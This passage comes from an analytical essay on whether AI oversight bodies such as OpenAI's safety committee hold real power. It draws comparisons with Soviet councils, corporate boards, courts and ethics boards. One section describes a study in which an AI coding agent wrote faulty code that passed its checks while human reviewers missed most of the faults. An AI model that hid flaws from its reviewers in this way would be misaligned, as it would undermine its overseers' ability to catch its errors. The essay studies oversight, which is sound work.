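This kind of study can describe a pattern and suggest how it arises, but it cannot show that competition caused it. Frimpong selected companies that faced strong competition and had known controversies over ethics, so the study has no company with less competition or controversy for comparison. One person did all the coding, without access to internal decisions. The treatment of Microsoft is particularly weak, because Frimpong acknowledges less visible evidence of conflict there but still counts the company as showing the risk. Kolter's testimony about delayed releases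 at OpenAI suggests that competition does not always leave overseers powerless.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) goes further, proposing that additional regulation can reduce an organisation's control over its AI systems. New rules lead to new committees, which divide authority among more people. Some committees exist mainly to demonstrate compliance. The organisation also buys more systems and compliance tools from suppliers whose products it cannot inspect. In an emergency, each department waits for another to act. Decoupling only separates the official structure from daily work, but in governance inversion the growth of that structure helps cause the loss of control.

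The paper offers six propositions for others to test and reports no tests itself. The cases give the paper limited support. Divided authority over local departments probably weakened the soviets. But VTsIK had stopped meeting regularly before the Congress gave its Presidium more formal powers, so those powers cannot have caused the decline. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general gave its safety committee a firmer legal basis, and the American privacy board stopped functioning because it had too few members, not too many procedures. Rost also rates accountability as strong in the heavily regulated American system for approving medical devices that use AI.

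Governments tend to regulate AI most heavily where it is complex and the stakes are high, as in banking and medicine. Organisations in these fields might have trouble controlling their systems under any rules. Any future test will have to account for this, and would be more informative if it measured how quickly similar organisations can shut down a faulty system before and after a new rule takes effect.

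## How to tell a powerless body from one that rarely needs to object

An oversight body that never objects may be powerless, or it may be so strong that nobody sends it a proposal it would reject. Counting objections cannot distinguish the two. Better evidence includes what happens before a vote, whether the body can get information that others would rather withhold, and what happens to people who ignore it. Much of this evidence is private, so the real authority of most AI oversight bodies remains uncertain.

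### What twenty approvals show

Take an invented body that has reviewed 20 proposals without objecting to any. Suppose that, before seeing this record, we thought it equally likely to be working or powerless. Suppose also that a working body objects to 10 percent of proposals and a powerless one to 1 percent, perhaps over trivial matters. A working body would then approve 20 in a row with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and a powerless one with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The chance that this body is working falls from 50 percent to

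0.12 / (0.12 + 0.82) ≈ 13 percent.

Now suppose the company's staff know what a working body would reject, and fix or drop most of it beforehand. A working body might then object to only 2 percent of proposals, and the same record leaves a 45 percent chance that the body is working.

| A working body objects to | Its chance of 20 approvals in a row | Chance it is working after no objections | Chance it is working after one objection |
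|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of proposals | 12% | 13% | 62% |
| 2% of proposals | 67% | 45% | 62% |

With deterrence, it would take about 188 reviews without an objection to bring the chance down to 13 percent, or almost 19 years at ten major releases a year. A single objection is much more informative, unless the company arranged it for show.

Disagreements about an oversight body that rarely objects are often about how much it deters bad proposals. Staff will hold back such proposals only if they have some reason to expect a refusal, though the body's defenders can always claim that it deters a great deal. A body that has refused something important, or imposed visible consequences on a company for ignoring it, has a better claim to be deterring bad proposals than one that has approved everything since it was founded.

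### What boards do before they vote

A company board's votes can reveal little about its power. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examines a year of detailed minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. It codes 2,459 decisions and updates from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

The boards rejected all or part of a chief executive's proposal only 2.5 percent of the time, and managers offered them a single option in 99 percent of cases. But the boards asked for more information on 8 percent of the issues, and on about another 8 percent they changed a proposal or made their own. In 63 percent of meetings they did at least one of these things or rejected at least part of a proposal.

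Some disagreements ended before the board voted. The 2011 working paper *What do Boards Really Do?* describes two boards that wanted large cuts to the annual budget. One made its chief executive prepare a new budget. The other's chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the original. An outsider who saw only the second board's vote would not have known that it had objected and backed down.

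The boards' greatest successes could be just as hard to see. Four of the companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive during the year. In at least two cases the board had forced the change, although the departure could have looked voluntary to outsiders.

But an active board did not necessarily control the most important decisions. One board spent parts of two meetings working out which employees should get company cars, and wrote a new policy. Elsewhere in the sample, a chief executive chose a major new strategic partner and told the board afterwards. That board's only formal decision on the partnership was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

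The sample is small and unusual. Government ministers appointed most of the directors, who earned only a modest fee per meeting, and the minutes leave out private conversations. The study is good evidence that a board can rarely refuse and still provide real supervision, but the 2.5 percent figure may not apply to an AI company's board.

A second example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the American court that authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents. According to The Washington Times (2018), it had a reputation as a "rubber stamp" because it had rejected only 21 applications in about 40 years. Figures for 2025 from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) show that the number of rejections depends heavily on when the counting starts.

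| What the count covers | Applications | Changed or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Final applications for electronic surveillance | 250 | 8 (3%) |
| Proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches | 257 | 100 (39%) |

The government must normally submit a draft at least seven days before it wants the court to act. It can change or withdraw the draft after hearing the judges' concerns, so most changes never appear in the count of final applications. Not all the changes came from the judges, and some may have been minor, but the first row alone would still give a misleading picture of the court. Outsiders can see the second row because a 2015 law requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* every year.

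### Why activity is weak evidence too

A body can also meet regularly and achieve very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 international organisations meant to promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. She estimated how much each organisation's members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and links such as a common language. An organisation counted as alive if it met during the year and its members traded at least that much. If it kept operating but its members traded less, she called it a "zombie".

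About 52 percent of the organisations were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were effectively dead. A measure based only on meetings would have classed most of the zombies as alive.

Trade is a crude measure of success, since a war or recession can reduce it whatever the organisation does. It also misses other ways in which some zombies were useful. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little for trade but became an important peacekeeping organisation. A safety board's accident record is a crude measure too, because it depends partly on luck and on how dangerous the technology is.

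Organisations were more likely to be alive if their permanent staff could act independently and worked in a city where capable people wanted to live. Gray judged the cities by the hardship pay the US State Department gives employees there. This measures staff quality only indirectly, but the result somewhat supports the idea that an overseer needs good staff of its own.

*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a later policy brief (Gray, 2026), recommends comparing an organisation's current meetings and output with its past ones. This would have exposed VTsIK's decline in 1919, when its regular meetings stopped. But it would have suggested a recovery in 1921, when VTsIK was meeting again even as the Politburo was taking over the main decisions.

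Gray also warns against closing inactive bodies too quickly. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, founded in 1948 to help run the Marshall Plan, had lost its main purpose by the late 1950s. Its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and gave it new work on economic policy and statistics.

### Six better tests

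The tests below can help show whether a body affects decisions even when it rarely votes against them. Each can be faked, so they are most useful together.

| Test | What outsiders can check | How a company or government could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals change before the vote | Drafts, final versions and the reasons for changes | Put something unacceptable in the draft in order to remove it |
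| The body gets information over resistance | Requests that managers first refused, and when they gave way | Stage a refusal, or hand over many harmless documents |
| It can convene itself | Its rules, and meetings that its own members called | Hold extra meetings that decide nothing |
| It has its own staff and lawyers | Its budget, and who hires and dismisses them | Lend it employees who will later return to their old managers |
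| It records dissent | Votes and minority opinions | Appoint a token critic, or edit the minutes |
| Ignoring it has consequences | Reversed decisions, penalties and court orders | Punish trivial breaches and overlook serious ones |

Changes to proposals are probably the best evidence of deterrence, because they show that the body shaped proposals without having to reject them. The reasons for the changes matter as much as their number. A hundred corrections to wording would mean less than one dangerous experiment that staff cancelled because they expected a refusal. Cancelled proposals are the hardest to find, since they may never reach the body.

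When two bodies vote the same way, how they handled information can distinguish them. In the Israeli study, two chief executives asked their boards to approve expensive early retirement plans. Both boards agreed, but only the second examined what it was approving. The first board was given a total cost with no explanation of what it included, and approved the plan almost at once. The second was given detailed costs, but still waited until the next meeting for the criteria for choosing who could retire.

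An oversight body's power to call its own meetings matters most in a crisis. If only management can call a meeting, management can avoid an objection by waiting until the decision has taken effect. Independent lawyers matter because the body may need advice on whether it can stop something the company wants to do, and the company's lawyers represent the company in that dispute.

A lack of recorded dissent is weak evidence of powerlessness. The Israeli boards split on only about 3 percent of decisions, partly because directors who had argued against a proposal often still voted with the majority. Recorded dissent is still useful evidence, especially if the dissenters keep their seats afterwards.

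Consequences for defying an oversight body are harder to fake because someone has to suffer them. But a body that everyone obeys will have no record of punishing anyone, so this test, like counting objections, can't distinguish it from a powerless one. When no one has defied the body, outsiders can at least check whether a court or regulator could enforce its decisions.

### VTsIK and OpenAI's safety committee

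The table applies the six tests to VTsIK between 1919 and 1922 and to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

| Test | VTsIK, 1919–22 | OpenAI's committee, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals change | Rarely in 1919, by critics' accounts; members developed several laws in 1922 | Two formal delays, according to its chair; what changed is unknown |
| Information over resistance | Unknown | It has held up reviews to get information; whether it has ever overcome resistance is unknown |
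| Convenes itself | Regular meetings stopped in 1919; whether members could have forced one is unknown | Unknown |
| Own staff and lawyers | Some members worked for the departments they were checking; lawyers unknown | No dedicated staff publicly known; lawyers unknown |
| Recorded dissent | Critics spoke, but the Politburo sometimes cut criticism from published records | None published |
| Consequences | A member proposed prosecuting officials who ignored a resolution; the outcome is unknown | No known defiance; California's attorney general could take the company to court |

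VTsIK would have done better on these tests in November 1917, when it had just overturned an order and its members openly challenged the cabinet. The tests can therefore detect a decline that the 1918 constitution did not show.

The evidence that OpenAI's committee has real power is better than it was for VTsIK in 1919, but too much is unknown for a firm verdict. Its chair, Zico Kolter, described a lack of resistance, which could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority or that the committee has not yet asked for anything the company badly wanted to refuse.

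OpenAI could answer many of these questions without revealing commercial secrets. It could publish how many proposals the committee received each year, how many were changed or dropped before a decision, and how long each delay lasted. Congress gets similar figures from the surveillance court, even though the court handles highly classified material.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI systems as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is the right aim, but nobody can directly observe the harm that would have happened without the overseer. The paper leaves open how to evaluate oversight.

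The problem is a practical one because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained and whether the system has a stop button. A company could satisfy both items with an overseer who never notices an error. Experiments can measure whether overseers catch mistakes, but running them is expensive, and results from a hospital may not apply to a bank.

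*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls an arrangement "fictional human oversight" when its reviewers cannot really exercise independent judgement. It recommends testing whether the reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer.

One direct test is to plant an error and see whether the overseer finds it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults that had usable results. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

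People who found a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A log of clicks and comments could therefore make careful reviewers look idle.

A visible failure seemed to make the programmers more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed openly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code followed the failure. The samples are small, and programmers working alone for an hour or two are very different from a board committee. But if the pattern holds more widely, an overseer's behaviour just after a scandal is a poor guide to how it will behave a year later.

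Another approach is to compare how often reviewers overrule an AI system with how often the system is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrules a system with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing it. This is too strict for a short record. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, there is an 82 percent chance that 20 outputs contain no errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that frequent corrections do not prove good oversight either, since a reviewer can also change outputs that were right.

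Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows there is something to find. An outside evaluator could put one serious flaw in each of five safety reports for a committee. Suppose a working committee catches 40 percent of such flaws, about the same share as the programmers caught, and a powerless one objects to 5 percent. If the committee missed all five, the chance that it was working would fall from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Deterrence could not explain the misses, so five planted flaws would be more informative than 20 ordinary approvals. The evaluator would have to keep the flaws secret during the review and reveal them before anyone acted on the reports.

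This test would show only whether the committee notices problems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument that an effective overseer needs four things: the power to affect outcomes, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. To test its power, a company could let the committee halt a training run without warning and measure how long the staff took to comply. Intentions are harder to test, since Rabkrin in 1930 might have passed both tests while serving the leaders it most needed to check.

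## Where the comparison with companies and regulators fails

The largest differences between the soviets and AI oversight bodies are force and law. The Bolsheviks arrested their opponents, and no independent court could make them obey the 1918 constitution. Members of an AI oversight body can object in public without going to prison, and courts can enforce at least some of their rights. But few people are entitled to sue, and a lawsuit may take much longer than building and releasing a model.

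### Governing and reviewing

The soviets claimed to govern. The Bolsheviks followed Karl Marx, who had praised the Paris Commune of 1871 for both making laws and carrying them out. VTsIK therefore lost the work it existed to do when Sovnarkom took over lawmaking. An AI oversight body, by contrast, only reviews what others do. OpenAI's safety committee loses nothing when managers decide what to build, because that decision was always the managers' job. A company's managers can thus make nearly all its decisions without taking over its overseers' work.

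The difference between governing and reviewing is smaller than it looks, because VTsIK was also a reviewer. It could annul decrees and dismiss commissars, but it largely stopped using those powers too. Rabkrin never governed, yet it ended up serving the leaders Lenin had wanted it to check. Some AI oversight bodies also do more than review, since they can halt a release or elect directors.

A narrow remit keeps overseers from being absorbed in administration, as many members of VTsIK were. But a body with one important power can lose most of its influence if that power stops mattering. Suppose a company earned most of its money from a model that it used internally and never released. A committee that could only halt releases could then stop little of the company's business, even though its charter had not changed.

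### Members who can speak, resign and sue

No AI company can ban a rival party or send soldiers to disperse a committee, which rules out any close comparison with the local soviets of 1918. Deputies who approved every law in 1938 had good reason to fear arrest, so their votes are almost no evidence of what they thought. A director or trustee who objects today risks little more than losing their position, so their silence is somewhat better evidence that they have seen nothing intolerable, although confidentiality duties limit what they can publish.

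A board can be free to object without controlling the decision, as Axon's ethics board found before most of its members resigned. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a longer example, because its directors stayed and fought. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines the independent board that Unilever agreed to when it bought the company in 2000. The independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity", but Unilever kept control of finances and operations.

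Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board decided, over Unilever's objections, not to renew the licence of the firm that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the Israeli-occupied territories. At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities.

| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Unilever gives the Israeli firm permanent rights to sell the ice cream there |
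| July 2022 | The board sues Unilever |
| December 2022 | They settle, and Unilever promises $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, among other things |
| March 2024 | An arbitrator upholds Unilever's refusal to fund the first groups the board's chair chose |
| November 2024 | The board sues again, alleging blocked donations and censored posts, which Unilever denies |
| June 2025 | Unilever stops funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying its trustees had resisted an audit |
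| December 2025 | Unilever completes the separation of its ice cream brands into another company |

The directors went to court and got some concessions, but the ice cream stayed on sale in Israel. Fried and Reiter conclude that such directors can have too much power, because these directors hurt Unilever's investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. *Social Mission Impossible (2024)* argues instead that the arrangement exposes a company with a social purpose to an unchecked parent. Both readings fit the facts, since the board had enough authority to start an expensive conflict but Unilever controlled the assets that decided how it ended.

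The size of the damage is uncertain, because Unilever also published disappointing results that July. Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute they cover.

### Who can enforce a charter

The 1918 constitution relied on soviet bodies to restrain one another, and the party controlled all of them. AI overseers are better protected because courts can enforce charters, contracts and statutes, but a court acts only when someone with legal standing brings a case. This is a problem when the intended beneficiary is the public, or all of humanity, because there may be no one with standing to sue on their behalf.

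| Duty | Who can go to court | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit must pursue its charitable mission | Mainly the state attorneys general | They pressed OpenAI to drop its first restructuring plan |
| OpenAI must keep its 2025 agreement with California | California's attorney general | An investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but no known lawsuit |
| A Delaware public benefit corporation's directors must balance profit against other interests | Stockholders with 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | According to Fried and Reiter, no court has given specific guidance on the balance |
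| A company's directors must try to monitor its most serious risks | Stockholders, on the company's behalf | Such claims are hard to win |
| The government must respect any legal protection from dismissal | The dismissed official | Two privacy board members won, but an appeals court suspended the order |

Elon Musk's lawsuit shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce OpenAI's mission. Musk had donated $38 million to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The court dismissed the claims he made on the nonprofit's behalf because he had no standing to represent it. In a brief opposing Musk's request to remove Sam Altman as a director, OpenAI (2026) argued that California law allows only another director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general to make such a request.

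Musk also asked California's attorney general for permission to sue as a "relator", a private person who brings a case in the state's name. The attorney general refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk owned a competing AI company, which seems a good reason not to let him sue on the public's behalf.

The remaining claim was that OpenAI had misused Musk's own gifts. In March 2025 the judge indicated that his standing depended on whether those gifts had created a charitable trust (Fortune, 2025). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so it never decided the merits (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that the verdict left open whether donors to a nonprofit AI laboratory can challenge its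 conversion. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, take the case as evidence that private individuals can't be relied on to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

OpenAI's safety commitments therefore depend heavily on two elected attorneys general. They have leverage over the company and have used it, which no outside official could do against the Communist Party. But they can also agree to relax the terms. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Fried as saying he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure made a share offering difficult.

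A stock market listing makes it much easier for stockholders to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. In a company worth $1 trillion, it would lower the stake needed to sue from 2 percent of the shares, worth $20 billion, to $2 million, which thousands of investors could afford. But most people buy shares to make money, and few would sue directors for making too much of it. The public cannot sue in their place because, as Anthropic describes ordinary company law, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

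OpenAI's charter also says that directors are not liable for considering only the mission in safety decisions. This protects a board that delays a profitable model, but gives the public no way to demand a delay. According to its designers, Anthropic's trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. Neither has an obvious reason to sue the trustees for being too lenient with management.

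The duty to monitor risks may be more useful. Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides on companies and AI, explains that Delaware boards must have systems to monitor "mission-critical" risks, and that a board that doesn't try to set them up breaches its duty of loyalty. The leading case involved another ice cream company, Blue Bell, whose board had no system to oversee food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. In 2019, Delaware's highest court let a stockholder's lawsuit proceed. Catastrophic misuse of a model might well count as a mission-critical risk for an AI company.

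But this duty requires only an honest effort. A safety committee that meets regularly and receives reports might satisfy a court even if it never changes a decision. The law could then encourage the ceremonial structures that Meyer and Rowan described.

Legal enforcement is still the strongest reason to expect AI oversight bodies to do better than the soviets. It is weakest where the only people who can sue have no reason to, or where the harm happens before a court hears the case. Musk's case was about two years old when it reached trial. Courts can issue emergency orders much sooner, but the judge refused Musk's request for one against an early version of the restructuring.

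### One party and many pressures

The Communist Party could instruct its members in a soviet and discipline those who disobeyed. Nobody has that power over a company's directors. Investors, employees, customers and competitors all put pressure on them, but these groups often disagree. Google's employees, for example, protested against military work that the government was willing to pay for.

These groups can still push a board in the same direction without taking orders from anyone. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees, its investors and Microsoft all wanted Altman back, each for their own reasons. Competition can have a similar effect across an industry. Fried and Reiter argue that if one company gives up a profitable opportunity for the sake of its mission, companies without such overseers will take it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-offering documents as claiming that the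 company will lose to its rivals unless AI can speed up its own improvement. Sarah Kreps asked in ABC News whether American companies would reconsider their safeguards if Chinese models had fewer.

Commercial pressure has less influence over any single vote than party discipline did, but it may last longer. The Soviet leadership could change its policy, as it did in the mid-1920s and again in 1988, whereas a company cannot end competition by itself.

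The balance between these groups also depends on who holds the votes. At OpenAI, holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the nonprofit can remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year, but the nonprofit can immediately choose their replacements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company's strategic business partners mainly hold shares without ordinary voting rights. Because the founders also hold 50.1 percent of general votes, the trust would be less exposed to investors and more dependent on those seven people.

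In June 2026, Fried said he expected the trustees to stay cautious because investors could end Anthropic's trust and the trustees "don't want to be thrown out". Anthropic later published a plan to give its founders a majority of general votes, which would make it much harder for outside investors to threaten to end the trust. That would reduce the pressure on trustees, but it would also weaken a restraint on any who misuse their position.

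The Soviet comparison is little help with the danger that an overseer who answers to nobody will act rashly, because the soviets' main problem was weakness. Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's old board as this kind of overseer, since it tried to dismiss Altman and ended up with him back in charge and most of the directors gone. They suggest that the company may have become less safe when researchers such as Ilya Sutskever later left. This is speculative, as they acknowledge that the directors may have had other reasons for the dismissal. But an AI oversight body could plausibly lose power by using it badly, which none of the soviet cases prepares us for.

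### A thousand delegates and a committee of five

The later Congresses of Soviets brought more than a thousand people together for about a week a year, too little time to study complicated drafts. A committee of five specialists can read the documents, question the staff and meet again the next morning. In this respect OpenAI's safety committee is more like the Politburo than the Congress, and the Politburo gained power partly because it could meet so often.

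Because an AI committee is small, it is less likely to lose its decisions to a smaller group acting for it, but it is easier to control through appointments. Controlling a congress of a thousand took more than 500 reliable delegates, while a committee of five takes only three. Vacancies also matter more on a small committee, as the American privacy board found.

A large assembly also has more witnesses than an expert committee. Martov told the Seventh Congress that VTsIK had stopped meeting, and historians can still read his complaint. A committee member may make an equally serious objection in a private meeting that leaves no public record. Expertise helps the committee find problems but does not help outsiders learn what it found.

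### Regulators lose power in the open

The soviets kept their legal powers while others took over their decisions. An American agency more often loses power through an official act, such as a dismissal, a budget cut or a new mandate. Reporters can describe the change the same day, the people affected can sue, and voters can respond. When the privacy board lost its quorum, for example, the date was known without a search through old attendance records.

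Elected leaders may also have a legitimate claim to direct a regulator. A party that campaigns for lighter regulation and wins a free election can say that voters approved it, whereas the Bolsheviks could not say this about the soviets' decline because they had barred other parties from competing. If Congress then halves an AI agency's budget, the agency will be weaker and the decision may be unwise, but the public will have got roughly what it voted for. Calling that agency hollowed out would confuse a policy disagreement with a failure of democratic control.

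This defence is much weaker when a president prevents an agency from doing work that Congress has required. If a board's seats are left empty, the statute remains in force but most of the work it was meant to ensure stops. This is close to VTsIK's position in 1919. The Supreme Court's recent decision on removals strengthens the president's legal position, but the right to dismiss members does not settle whether Congress's instructions should still be carried out.

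Some losses are hard to see even in an open system. Experienced staff leave one at a time, and an agency can stop taking difficult cases without announcing it. Outsiders would then need the same evidence about the agency as about a company committee, especially on whether the agency still obtains information that companies would rather withhold.

### One failure cannot give a probability

Soviet history cannot show how likely an AI oversight body is to lose its power. It concerns one country, much of the evidence comes from a civil war, and the soviets are an obvious comparison because they failed. Even if the Bolsheviks exaggerated the demands of war, few companies or regulators face similar demands. The national soviets, local soviets and Rabkrin are not independent cases either, since the same party controlled them all.

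Studying only failures can make a harmless feature look dangerous. Suppose 90 of 100 oversight bodies share members with the organisation they oversee, and 18 of those 90 lose their power, as do 2 of the other 10. The failure rate is 20 percent in both groups, so the overlap makes no difference in this example. But someone who studied only the 20 failures would find shared members in 90 percent of them and might blame the overlap.

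*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. Like the Soviet comparison, these works rely on a single historical case and a possibly biased record, with no way to see what would have happened otherwise. The Soviet record is biased partly because the Politburo removed some criticism from published proceedings, and partly because some of the best surviving descriptions come from people who had lost political arguments, such as Osinsky and Martov.

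Hatz nevertheless argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ greatly. People can draw concepts from it, learn which mistakes to avoid and find options they had not considered. Differences can also be informative, for example when they explain why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a reasonable defence, but the review covered only works that engaged closely with nuclear history and made recommendations about AI, and that selection made the comparison likely to look useful.

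*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* uses the history of oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented important data, but sensibly does not suggest that AI companies share those companies' motives or will follow the same path. Similarly, the Bolsheviks' reasons for weakening the soviets are not evidence of what an AI company's managers intend.

### Precedents that may fit better

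A better precedent would draw on many small expert bodies inside modern organisations, so that researchers could compare those that kept their authority with those that lost it.

Ben & Jerry's has a legal structure similar to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Fried and Reiter know of only these three companies where self-appointed overseers can override investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission. Foundations control Novo Nordisk and, through a trust, Hershey, but the foundations' missions fit well with making a profit. A few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, could show how boards balance their duties, but they are much smaller than the leading AI companies and their products are far less dangerous.

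Company audit committees offer many more cases. These committees of directors oversee a company's accounts, and like AI safety committees they rely on managers for much of their information. Enron had one, chaired by a retired accounting professor, when it collapsed in 2001. The following year the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed American companies to fill these committees with independent directors. It also let the committees hire advisers at the company's expense, put them in charge of the outside auditor, and required a way for employees to complain anonymously. Researchers can compare thousands of audit committees and count how often companies later had to correct their accounts, but AI safety has no equally settled standard for what counts as an error.

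Research ethics boards may be the best precedent for deciding whether to release an AI model. In the United States, these boards review most federally funded research on people before it starts. Each needs at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one who is not a scientist. University officials can stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has rejected. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its most dangerous models.

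Ethics boards also have outside enforcement behind them. In July 2001 federal regulators suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. Universities therefore have a strong reason to take their boards seriously, even though many board members are university employees.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that it had tested three commercial ethics boards, which earn fees from the organisations whose research they review, by sending them a proposal for a fake medical device study. Two rejected the study and one approved it. Three boards are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but investigators could repeat the test with hundreds. The comparison with AI is limited because researchers can usually stop a study when something goes wrong, but a company cannot recall a model once people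 have downloaded it.
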